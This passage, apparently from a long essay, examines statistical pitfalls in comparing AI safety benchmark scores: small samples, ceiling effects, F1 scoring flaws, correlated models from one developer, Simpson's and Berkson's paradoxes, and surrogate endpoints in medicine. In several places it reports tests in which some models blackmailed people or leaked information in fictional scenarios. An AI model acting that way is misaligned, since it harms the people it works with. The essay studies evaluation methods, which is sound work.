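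However, 18 models is also a small sample. The interval around +0.02 runs from about −0.45 to +0.48, so a moderate trade-off may still exist. Wang and colleagues calculate that a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is at least 0.62. A link that fails to reach significance is therefore not necessarily absent.

Fisher's interval can also be too narrow. Among the first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records correlated at +0.85 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The interval for that figure is +0.43 to +0.97, but the correlation across 20 models was +0.16. The formula accounts for chance in drawing independent models from a single population, but not for a change in the kind of model tested or for researchers noticing the most striking of several correlations. With seven models and six independent comparisons,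 at least one correlation would reach 0.5 in either direction about 82% of the time, even if all the true correlations were zero.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 models' scores on four benchmarks, two benchmarks at a time, making six comparisons. Models that were more vulnerable to prompt injection on AgentDojo were less likely to break ethical or legal rules to meet a target in ODCV-Bench (Kendall's τ = −0.53, p = 0.016). This apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety may be due to chance. Six independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value that low about 9% of the time by luck, and the result did not pass a correction for multiple tests. It also depends partly on one model, Grok 4.20, without which τ is about −0.44 when calculated from the published scores.

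### Ceilings and floors

A benchmark cannot rank models that all get the same score. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested resistance to jailbreak prompts. With one role-play prompt, 11 of the 22 models refused every request. Plain harmful requests were hardly more informative, because every model refused between 83% and 100% of them. When they averaged over three different jailbreak prompts, no model had a perfect score, and the correlation between jailbreak resistance and AgentHarm safety, with knowledge held fixed, rose from +0.50 to +0.72.

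A ceiling on test scores can weaken a measure's link to harm, but it can also produce an apparent reversal. Suppose a safety test separates weak models well, while strong models all score between 98% and 100%. Among the weak models, higher scores correlate with less harm. Among the strong models, the ranking is mostly luck, so the correlation has the wrong sign about half the time. An analyst who compared the two groups might conclude that the measure reverses as capability grows, when the test has just become too easy.

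Scores that are all close to zero cause the same problem. In Li and colleagues' study, ten of the 12 models scored exactly zero on InjecAgent because none of the 50 attacks succeeded. Of the 66 pairs of models, 45 are therefore ties, and every other pair includes Grok 4.20 or Llama 4 Maverick. Grok scored above zero because of a single successful attack. InjecAgent hardly ranks these models, yet Li and colleagues conclude that the four benchmarks rank models in unrelated ways. The ten tied models may also differ in reality, since zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%.

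*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as *saturated* when its top models score near the ceiling and statistical tests cannot tell them apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

More careful scoring can recover some of the lost information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that scores models on which questions they answered safely as well as how many. The method still distinguished between models whose ordinary safety scores were above 0.95. But no scoring method can distinguish between models that gave equally safe answers to every question, so separating those models requires harder questions.

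### Scoring rules that reward a constant answer

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π = 0.527 and F1 = 0.690. This is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

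This weakness of F1 has been known since at least 2014, when Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by labelling every case positive. Correctly recognising a negative case, here a harmless record, does not directly raise F1.

Two real models show how much this can hide. The recall figures below, and the F1 for Llama, follow from the other published scores.

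| | Unsafe records caught (recall) | Harmless records recognised (specificity) | Average of the two (balanced accuracy) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 100% | 4% | 52% | about 0.70 |
| o3-mini | about 55% | 97% | 76% | 0.70 |

By F1, Llama and o3-mini are equally good. By balanced accuracy, Llama barely beats a coin toss.

The choice of score can even change the sign of a correlation. Wang and colleagues also placed the models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, then correlated how often each model avoided doing so with its R-Judge score, holding knowledge fixed. The correlation was +0.41 when the R-Judge score was specificity and −0.46 when it was recall, even though the models and their answers were the same. A model that readily says "unsafe" tends to have high recall and low specificity,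 so the two scores can easily rank models in opposite ways. Neither correlation was significant, but two papers that each reported a different one could seem to contradict each other.

AgentHarm's safety score is one minus the share of each harmful task that the model completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models (0.89) but one of the lowest scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so it may have seemed safe partly because it couldn't complete the harmful tasks.

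### Models from one developer

Fisher's formula assumes independent models, but models from one company often share training data and methods, and some are built from the same earlier model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, with 349 models, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies, so testing one model from each company would reduce the dependence but not remove it.

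Statisticians express the information lost to correlation as an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. For an average over n observations with correlation c between each pair, it is n/(1 + (n − 1)c). In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified the same software packages, and their answers had a correlation of about 0.52. The five answers were therefore as informative as 5/3.1, or about 1.6, independent ones.

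For a correlation between two scores, the loss in effective sample size depends on how similar each developer's models are on both scores, and c is roughly the product of the two similarities. Suppose six developers each contribute three models, and the similarity within each developer is 0.8 on both scores. Then c is 0.64, and the 18 models provide about as much information as 18/(1 + 2 × 0.64), or eight, independent models. A correlation that looked reliable with 18 models might therefore be due to chance.

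One remedy is to recompute the correlation with each developer left out in turn. In Wang and colleagues' study, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was +0.02 with every developer included, but ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when one was left out. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) instead shuffles scores only among models of the same family, which preserves the differences between families. If the shuffled data give correlations as strong as the real one, the differences between families are enough to explain it.

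### More capable, but less well behaved?

One result in Wang and colleagues' study could itself be a reversal. More capable models, as measured by combined MMLU and GPQA scores, succeeded more often at 40 simulated retail tasks (ρ = +0.60, 20 models) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in the fictional scenarios (ρ = −0.44, 21 models).

The researchers then added 19 more models to the blackmail and leak test. The correlation was +0.07 among these 19 and −0.16 across all 40. This suggests that the original figure depended partly on which models were tested, but does not prove it. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so there may have been no real change. The original figure was also uncertain, with an interval of −0.85 to +0.09. The researchers did not repeat the retail tasks with the added models.

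Within single developers, the correlations between capability and safety have mixed signs:

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

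The 12 correlations in the table are weak evidence that capability makes models safer at OpenAI and Anthropic and more dangerous at Mistral, because none would pass the usual 5% threshold on its own. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 18 of these give a rank correlation of at least 0.4 in size. Even a perfect −1.00 or +1.00 occurs by chance one time in twelve.

Differences in the *level* of safety are easier to see. Among models with nearly the same capability score, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99% of the time, Grok 4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%. Such gaps can create or hide a pooled correlation, depending on which developers a study includes.

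### Reversals that survive

The sceptical argument applies mainly to comparisons between models, because there are few models to compare. It is weaker against the optimisation experiments, in which researchers drew hundreds of answers to each question from one model and found that quality fell. Researchers can make such a curve as precise as they like by drawing more answers, but they still need to test other models to find out how general it is.

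Some comparisons between models also hold up. The reversal between therapy and advice that Eshuijs and colleagues found kept the same signs when they resampled their training runs and when they left out one model at a time. In Wang and colleagues' study, across the 20 models with both results, capability's correlation with good behaviour was 1.00 lower than its correlation with task success, with an interval of 0.49 to 1.48. The gap stayed between 0.90 and 1.16 whichever developer they left out. Among those models, capability was clearly a better guide to task success than to good behaviour. This doesn't show that capability makes behaviour worse, because its correlation with good behaviour could still be zero.

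A claim of reversal needs a confidence interval for each of the two correlations and for the difference between them. With ten independent models in each regime, correlations of −0.5 and +0.5 differ significantly from each other, but neither differs significantly from zero. Each would have to exceed about 0.63 in size to establish its sign. Many papers omit even basic tests. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

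The claimed reversal should also hold after correcting for every comparison the researchers made, including unreported ones, and after removing any one developer from the data. There should be no large group of tied scores at the top or bottom, and the scores should be clearly better than those of a program that always gives the same answer. The link should keep the same sign under other reasonable scoring rules. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, an analysis of more than 40 benchmarks, found that overlooked choices of method can significantly change how far two benchmarks seem to agree.

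The hardest check is a prediction about new models, written down before anyone tests them. Before testing the last 13 of their added models, Wang and colleagues predicted that the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks across the whole set would be between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded the original −0.44. The result of −0.16 fell within the predicted range, but its interval ran from −0.54 to +0.22, which still included the original figure even with 40 models.

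## What to hold constant when comparing models

Refusal and harm were correlated at about +0.67 across the four invented models in the opening section, but at −1 within each pair of models with similar capability. The choice between these correlations depends partly on why capability is related to refusal and harm.

*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) explains why the data alone cannot determine whether to use separate or combined results. In 1981, the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick gave two interpretations of the same table. In the first, the table shows which patients took a drug and which recovered, split by sex. The drug cannot change a patient's sex, so a doctor should use the separate results for men and women. In the second, the table shows which plant variety gave a high yield, split by height. The variety affects height, so a farmer who wants a high yield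 should use the combined results.

Collecting more data would not help, because different causal stories can produce exactly the same table. The analyst has to know something about what influences what. Capability can play three roles:

| Role | Example | Hold it constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | refusal ← capability → harm | Yes |
| Intermediate step | size → capability → harm | Not to find the full effect of size |
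| Common effect | refusal → capability score ← true ability | No |

### Whether a safety method helps

A *confounder* is a third factor that influences both the proxy and the outcome. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* treats capability as a confounder to explain why refusals and harm rise together, and Ren and colleagues also treat it as a factor behind many safety scores. Refusals and harm can rise together in this way even if refusing never causes harm, so a developer who wants to know whether a safety method helps should compare models of equal capability.

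Pearl proves that if an action makes an event more likely in every subgroup, it also makes the event more likely in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Suppose that making models refuse more reduces harm among both weak and strong models, and does not turn weak models into strong ones. Then it must also reduce harm overall, so the pooled +0.67 cannot be the effect of refusing.

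Adjusting for a confounder can also reveal a link. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, one statistic had almost no pooled correlation with the outcome (−0.009), but a correlation of −0.127 with language held fixed. Screening the statistics by pooled correlation would have excluded it.

### Whether the next model will do more harm

Suppose a developer instead asks whether its next, larger model will do more harm. Capability is then an *intermediate step*, because a larger model does more harm partly by being more capable.

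In an invented example, each doubling of a model's size raises its capability score by 10 points, and every 10 points of capability add 3 percentage points of harm. The developer also does more safety work on its larger models, which removes 1 percentage point of harm per doubling. Each doubling therefore adds 2 percentage points of harm overall, but a comparison that holds capability constant shows a decrease of 1. That decrease is correct for two models of different size and equal capability. A forecast based on it would have the wrong sign, because the next model will be more capable as well as larger.

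Statisticians call the +2 the *total effect* of size and the −1 its *direct effect*. The two often differ in sign. For example, smallpox inoculation killed some recipients but saved many more by preventing the disease.

Some safety methods work partly by making a model less capable, for example by removing its knowledge of dangerous subjects. Holding capability constant leaves out that part of the benefit. A company deciding whether to use such a method probably wants to know its total effect, while a researcher who suspects that the method only weakens the model wants to know its direct effect, with capability held constant.

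A forecast also requires fewer assumptions than an estimate of cause and effect. It works as long as the old trend continues, whatever the reason for the trend, but it may fail if the developer builds the next model differently.

### Models that companies never release

Holding something constant can also create a link that was not there. This happens when two factors both influence a third, their *common effect*, and the analyst looks only at cases where the common effect has a certain value. This is called Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital patients. A patient without diabetes must be in the hospital for some other reason, such as an inflamed gallbladder. Gallbladder disease can therefore seem rarer among diabetics in the hospital than among other patients, even if the two are unrelated in the general public.

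Companies select which models to release, somewhat as hospitals select which patients to admit. Suppose that ability and safety are independent, that the four kinds of model (strong or weak, safe or unsafe) are equally common, and that companies withhold only the models that are both weak and unsafe.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Share of released models that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | Released | Released | 50% |
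| Weak | Released | Withheld | 100% |

Among released models, half of the capable ones and all of the weak ones are safe. The correlation between capability and safety is −0.5 among released models but zero among all the models that companies built. An outside researcher might well conclude, wrongly, that capability makes models dangerous. Testing more released models would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

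The direction of the error depends on which models are missing. If companies withheld only models that are both able and unsafe, all the released able models would be safe but only half of the weak ones would be, and the correlation between ability and safety would be +0.5. A researcher who knows the release rule can sometimes correct the error. For example, if companies released one in ten of their weak and unsafe models, the researcher could count each of these ten times and recover the correct figure. This correction is impossible if companies release none of them.

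A researcher with data on every model can still make this mistake by adjusting for whether a company released each model, or for something that depends on release, such as the number of users.

### Low birth weight and low capability scores

Medical researchers have found a real example of this. Babies of mothers who smoke are more often underweight, and underweight babies are far more likely to die. But among underweight babies, those whose mothers smoke die less often than the others, which makes smoking look protective for small babies.

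The likely explanation is that other causes of low weight are more dangerous than smoking. Invented figures for 10,000 babies in each group show how this works:

| | Mother smokes | Mother does not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Underweight because of a serious defect | 100, of whom 50 die | 100, of whom 50 die |
| Underweight for other reasons | 900, of whom 18 die | 400, of whom 4 die |
| Death rate among all underweight babies | 6.8% | 10.8% |

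Among underweight babies without a birth defect, a mother's smoking doubles the death rate, from 1% to 2%. Among those with a defect, it makes no difference. Smoking still looks protective among underweight babies as a whole, because those born to smokers are less likely to have a defect. Smoking and birth defects both affect birth weight, so looking only at underweight babies creates a correlation between them.

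The same thing could happen with a capability score. Suppose a safety method slightly lowers the score, and badly chosen training data also lowers it and makes a model dangerous. Among models with low scores, those trained with the safety method are less likely to have had the bad data, so the method would look protective even if it did nothing to reduce harm.

The valid rate in the biological audit has a related fault, because it depends on refusals as well as ability. A model that answers everything and gets 40% right scores the same as a model that refuses half and gets 80% of the rest right, although the second is much more able. Holding the valid rate constant makes models that refuse more often look dangerous. This may be why the link between refusal and harm nearly vanished with a score based only on answered requests.

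### A rule for choosing controls

Pearl's *back-door criterion* covers all three roles. To estimate the effect of X on Y, one may hold Z constant if Z is not an effect of X and if Z blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Holding a confounder constant blocks such a path, but holding a common effect constant opens a path that it would otherwise block.

Adjusting for everything that happened before the safety method was applied can bias the comparison. Suppose cautious companies tend to commission outside reviews of their models and later to adopt the method, while other companies commission a review only when a model already seems dangerous. Among reviewed models, those without the method will then be unusually dangerous. Adjusting for the review would therefore make the method look better than it is, even though the review came first.

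Adjusting for every available factor isn't safe either. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't. Adjusting for age reverses the result, with smokers getting lower grades in every age group, and also adjusting for parents' income reverses it again. Researchers would need a causal account to know when to stop adjusting. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) argues that many of the main decisions in building language models are causal questions, so developers will often need such an account.

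### Scores from before training

Researchers often know how a model scored before a round of training, and have to decide whether to adjust for that score. The psychologist Frederic Lord showed in 1967 that this decision can change the conclusion. In his example, a university weighs its students in September and June. The boys' weights have the same distribution both times, and so do the girls'. One statistician concludes that the year affected neither group. Another compares boys and girls who weighed the same in September and finds that the boys gained more.

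The same puzzle can arise with safety scores. Suppose company A's models do harm in 10% of cases on average, both before and after training, and company B's do harm in 30%. Within each company, models that start 10 points above or below the company's average end up 5 points above or below it, respectively, on average. Among models that started at 20%, company A's therefore fall to 15% on average, while company B's rise to 25%. The average change is zero at both companies, but a comparison that adjusts for starting rate favours company A by 10 points.

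If we want to know how a model's company affects its change in harm, the starting harm score is an intermediate step, and the unadjusted answer of zero is the total effect. If A and B are instead two training methods, and a developer chose between them based on each model's starting harm score, that score is a confounder and the adjusted answer is better.

The figures would also be exactly the same if the training did nothing and half of the variation within each company were random measurement error. Company A's models that scored 20% would have been partly unlucky, so they would score lower the next time. Testing every model twice before training would reveal this, because the scores would already move back towards each company's average.

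### Five ways to hold capability constant

Once a researcher has decided to adjust for capability, there are several ways to do it:

| Method | What it assumes | Problem with few models | Problem with a noisy capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratifying (comparing models within bands of capability) | Models in a band are nearly equal | Too few models in each band | Some models are in the wrong band |
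| Matching (pairing models of equal capability) | Each model has a close partner | Many models have none | Partners may not be equal |
| Partial correlation | The link is the same at every capability | Very wide intervals | Part of the false link remains |
| Regression with an interaction term | The link changes steadily with capability | Needs far more models than an average link does | The change looks smaller than it is |
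| Multilevel model | Groups resemble one another | The assumptions can outweigh the data | The error remains unless the model includes it |

Stratifying is the easiest method to understand and check. It worked well in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* because each of the three models supplied 132 data points. Splitting 32 models into four bands of eight would leave so few in each band that any correlation between −0.70 and +0.70 within a band would be compatible with no link. Wider bands hold more models, but those models are less closely matched.

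A related method reweights the data so that every group has the same mix of cases. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tests whether AI agents behave the same way when the language changes. Shorter records of an agent's actions tended to score higher, and reweighting to a common mix of lengths reversed the apparent effect of two interventions. Reweighting is reasonable if length only distorts the score. But if an intervention works partly by making agents take fewer steps, reweighting may remove part of its real effect.

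Matching works best when researchers create the matches themselves. *LeakScale* (2026) measures how much training on test material changes a model's benchmark score by comparing versions that differ only in whether their training included it. Researchers could test a safety method similarly, by applying it to one of two copies of a model. Matching finished models from different companies is much harder, since there may be no weak model that refuses as often as the strictest strong one.

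Partial correlation uses all the models at once, but its estimate is still imprecise when there are few models. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) studied debates between copies of the same model. Across seven model families, two of its measures had a rank correlation of +0.89, or +0.77 with the models' initial accuracy held fixed. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the second figure runs from −0.12 to +0.97. The researchers sensibly treat the partial correlation as a check on their main result rather than as a separate test.

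A partial correlation can also hide the very thing one is looking for, because it gives a single average link. Regression with an interaction term lets the link vary:

harm = a + b × refusal + c × capability + d × refusal × capability

The slope for refusal is b + d × capability, which changes sign when capability equals −b/d. If b is −0.3 and d is 0.005, the slope is −0.1 for models with a capability score of 40 and +0.1 for those with a score of 80. With equal numbers of each, the partial correlation could be close to zero. Using an average slope can also lead to bad decisions. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a company doubled its rate of wrongly shipping changes by applying a pooled slope to a kind of product change that had a different slope.

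Comparing slopes between two equal halves of a sample takes more data than estimating one overall slope. The standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall slope, so detecting a difference as large as the overall slope takes about four times as many models as detecting the overall slope itself.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Multilevel models are a compromise between pooling all the data and analysing each group separately. If the groups are developers, the estimate for each one is a weighted average of its own result and the overall result. The weight on its own result is V/(V + E), where V is the variance in true results across developers and E is the error variance of that developer's result. Suppose one developer's slope is +0.6, the overall slope is −0.2, and E is three times V. Because the error is large, the developer's own slope gets a weight of only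 ¼. The estimate is then ¼ × 0.6 + ¾ × (−0.2) = 0, and the apparent reversal disappears.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends multilevel models for AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* supports this with a test of AI agents, in which a multilevel model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of results. The US standards agency NIST notes that multilevel models rely on more assumptions than simpler methods but offer some ways to check those assumptions.

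These advantages are greatest when questions or repeated attempts are scarce. Asking each model more questions does not add models or developers. With only six developers, it is hard to estimate how much developers vary, so the result can depend heavily on the *prior*, the range of values the analyst considers plausible beforehand. *PowerBench* (2026) used a multilevel model to compare refusals across 24 language models. In one comparison, the odds of refusal were 2.32 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.94 to 5.73, so the true odds could be nearly six times as high or no higher.

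### When the capability score is noisy

Holding the right variable constant doesn't fully remove its influence if it is measured poorly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings had a *reliability* of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variation reflected real differences in heat.

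A larger sample makes this worse, because a link that isn't there becomes more likely to reach statistical significance. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, with 30 observations and a reliability of 0.4, the false positive rate was 12% instead of the intended 5%. In another, with 30,000 observations and weaker correlations, it was 76%. Comparisons of 30 models are therefore less prone to these false positives, but mainly because such small samples have little power to detect any link, and the estimate is still wrong.

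It can even have the wrong sign. The partial correlation between a measure M and an outcome Y, with capability C held fixed, is

(r_MY − r_MC × r_YC) / √((1 − r_MC²)(1 − r_YC²))

where each r is an ordinary correlation. Suppose that capability has a correlation of 0.8 with both refusal and harm, and that refusal and harm have a correlation of 0.55. The partial correlation is (0.55 − 0.64)/0.36 = −0.25, so among equally capable models, those that refuse more do less harm. Noise in the capability score multiplies the 0.64, and both squared terms, by the score's reliability. At a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, the result is +0.08. At 0.4 it is +0.40. The small positive correlation left in the biological audit could therefore conceal a negative one.

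Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for the unreliability of each score. In the example, someone who knew that the reliability was 0.8 could recover the −0.25. When few models are being compared, though, the correlations and the reliability are both uncertain, so the corrected figure will be too.

A capability score may also measure different things in different models. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) analyses a public leaderboard with 4,576 models and six benchmarks. Many are modified versions of a few *base models*. Among the eight most common base models, the versions of five had nearly the same pattern of variation across the benchmarks, but those of Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and the smallest Qwen2.5 did not. Using only the 332 versions of Qwen2.5-14B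 filled in their missing scores more accurately than using the whole leaderboard.

Jin and colleagues treat the base model as a confounder that influences every capability, and they recommend controlling for it. Comparing versions of the same base model removes many hidden differences, but it also removes most of the differences in ability that come from building a larger model. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a safety measure's link to the real outcome will reverse in the next generation of models.

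## Whether a good correlation can guarantee that an intervention helps

Suppose a developer has held the right things constant and found that models with higher safety scores do less harm. Training a model to score higher may still not reduce harm, because training can raise the score in ways that the earlier data did not include. Medicine has studied this problem for decades. Measuring deaths makes a trial slow and expensive, so doctors often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size, as a proxy for the real outcome, which is the patient's survival or health.

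### Drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra, early beats. Several drugs suppress these beats, so doctors hoped the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did.

The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), one of three drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the researchers randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo. The drug had therefore already improved the proxy in every patient who received it in the randomized stage. After an average of ten months, 33 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died of an arrhythmia or suffered a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped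 giving both drugs. In the final count, reported by Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died of any cause (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Patients with fewer extra heartbeats were less likely to die, so the original correlation was real. But when the drugs reduced the extra beats in the trial, deaths rose. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Flecainide slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract, and in tissue that is short of blood this may let the signal circle back and start a dangerous rhythm. They also warn against applying the trial's results to everyone with heart disease, since most of its patients had had a heart attack within the previous month. Flecainide remains one of the most effective drugs for some rhythm disorders in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy.

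Other surrogates have worked. US regulators approved the leukaemia drug Gleevec because it improved blood counts, and later studies showed that it also improved survival, as Hsiao and Parast (2026) recount in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*. With the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the link disappeared but did not reverse: the drug cleared plaque from the brain but had no effect on how patients fared, according to Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*.

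### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, described a case in which a treatment raises the proxy and the proxy raises the outcome, yet the treatment lowers the outcome. They named this the *surrogate paradox*. Both links are average causal effects, so the paradox can arise even when the proxy really does influence the outcome.

In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three possible causes of this reversal. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists them as questions to ask about any proxy. One is a *direct effect* of the treatment on the outcome that bypasses the proxy, like flecainide's effect on damaged tissue. Similarly, training a language model to refuse dangerous requests more often might also make it more confident when it gives wrong medical advice.

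A correlation can also come from *confounding*. Careful companies may train their models to refuse more and also monitor their users for misuse. If the monitoring reduces harm and the refusals don't, a company that copies only the refusals will not get the benefit. Chen and colleagues' strict definition excludes this case because it requires the proxy to actually affect the outcome, but in practice people often have only a correlation.

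The remaining cause is that the treatment may improve the proxy in one group of people while the outcome depends on the proxy in another group. This can happen without any direct effect or confounding. For example, a training change could raise a safety score on common requests, where a point matters little, and lower it on more dangerous ones.

| Share of request types | Change in score | Harm prevented per point | Harm prevented |
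|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| 40% | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Average | +0.8 | 1.26 | −1.08 |

The average score rises by 0.8, and a point prevents 1.26 units of harm on average. Multiplying the two suggests that the change prevents about 1.01 units of harm, but in fact harm rises by 1.08. If a is the change in score and b is the harm that each point prevents, then

E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a,b)

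−1.08 = 1.008 − 2.088

The covariance is negative because the score rises for the request types where a point affects harm least and falls for those where it affects harm most. Even if only one request type in ten were dangerous, harm would rise by 0.12 while the average score rose by 1.7.

The formula also shows when such a reversal is impossible. The size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. So if both averages are positive, and the ratios of each standard deviation to its average multiply to less than 1, the average effect must be positive. Here the ratios are 1.84 and 1.13, which multiply to 2.07, so this condition doesn't rule out a reversal. A developer can calculate the ratio for the score from test results, but needs data on harm to calculate the ratio for harm per point.

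*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces Chen and colleagues' own example, which has the same structure. In 30% of patients, suppressing the extra beats raises the chance of survival by 98 percentage points, but an imaginary drug makes suppression 19 points less likely. In the other 70%, the drug makes suppression 97 points more likely, but suppression raises the chance of survival by only 1 point. On average, the drug raises the chance of suppression by 62.2 points and suppression raises the chance of survival by 30.1 points, yet the drug lowers the chance of survival by 4.9 points.

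The hidden factor that separates the two groups of patients causes the paradox here because it changes the size of both the drug's effect and suppression's effect. Yin and colleagues attribute the paradox to the factor's influence on both suppression and survival, but that influence alone is not enough. If the factor made some patients sicker without changing how the drug or suppression worked in them, the covariance would be zero.

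A treatment can also help on average while harming many people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes a constructed case in which no one's proxy gets worse under the treatment, and improving the proxy harms no one. The treatment improves the average outcome by 3 percentage points, but it harms 23.5% of people through a direct effect that bypasses the proxy. The paper's real example is warfarin, which prevents strokes but can cause fatal bleeding.

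### Conditions that rule out a reversal

Parast, Cai and Tian (2024) avoid the paradox by assuming three conditions, which Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026) restate in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*. In plain terms, they are:

1. *Dominance*: whatever score one picks, treated people are at least as likely as untreated people to exceed it.
2. *Monotonicity*: the average outcome never gets worse as the score rises.
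3. *No residual harm*: at any given score, treated people do at least as well on average as untreated people.

The proof is short. Let S₁ and S₀ be the scores with and without treatment, and let μ₁(s) and μ₀(s) be the average outcomes of treated and untreated people with score s. The treatment's effect on the outcome is then

E[μ₁(S₁)] − E[μ₀(S₀)] = {E[μ₁(S₁)] − E[μ₁(S₀)]} + {E[μ₁(S₀)] − E[μ₀(S₀)]}

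The first pair of braces contains the gain from moving people to higher scores, which cannot be negative given dominance and monotonicity. The second compares treated and untreated people with the same scores, so it cannot be negative if there is no residual harm.

Chen and colleagues' imaginary drug meets the first two conditions and fails the third badly. These survival rates follow from their figures:

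| | Patients whose extra beats stop | Survival if they stop | Survival if they continue | Survival overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 30.8% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Drug | 93.0% | 98.7% | 9.8% | 92.5% |

Confounding can produce the same pattern. If a treatment raises people's scores without making them healthier, they will do worse than untreated people with the same scores.

In a new study that measures only the proxy, however, researchers can check dominance but not monotonicity or residual harm, which require outcome data. They can check all three in an older study that measured both proxy and outcome, but there they already know whether the treatment helped. Hsiao and Parast therefore call it arguably irrelevant whether the conditions held in the old study. The guarantee depends on whether they hold in the new one. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a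 treatment that fails one may still be beneficial. For example, it might do slight harm at one score and a lot of good at all the others.

Yin and colleagues offer a less demanding criterion. When the proxy and outcome are both yes-or-no and the treatment acts only through the proxy, they prove that a reversal is impossible if the proxy's effect on the outcome is large enough. One sufficient threshold is the share of treated people with a bad proxy plus the share of untreated people with both a good proxy and a good outcome. For the imaginary drug, this is 0.070 + 0.302 = 0.372. The proxy's effect is only 0.301, so the criterion correctly gives no guarantee. Applying the criterion still requires knowing the size of that effect, and data on the proxy alone are not enough to establish that the treatment has no other route to the outcome.

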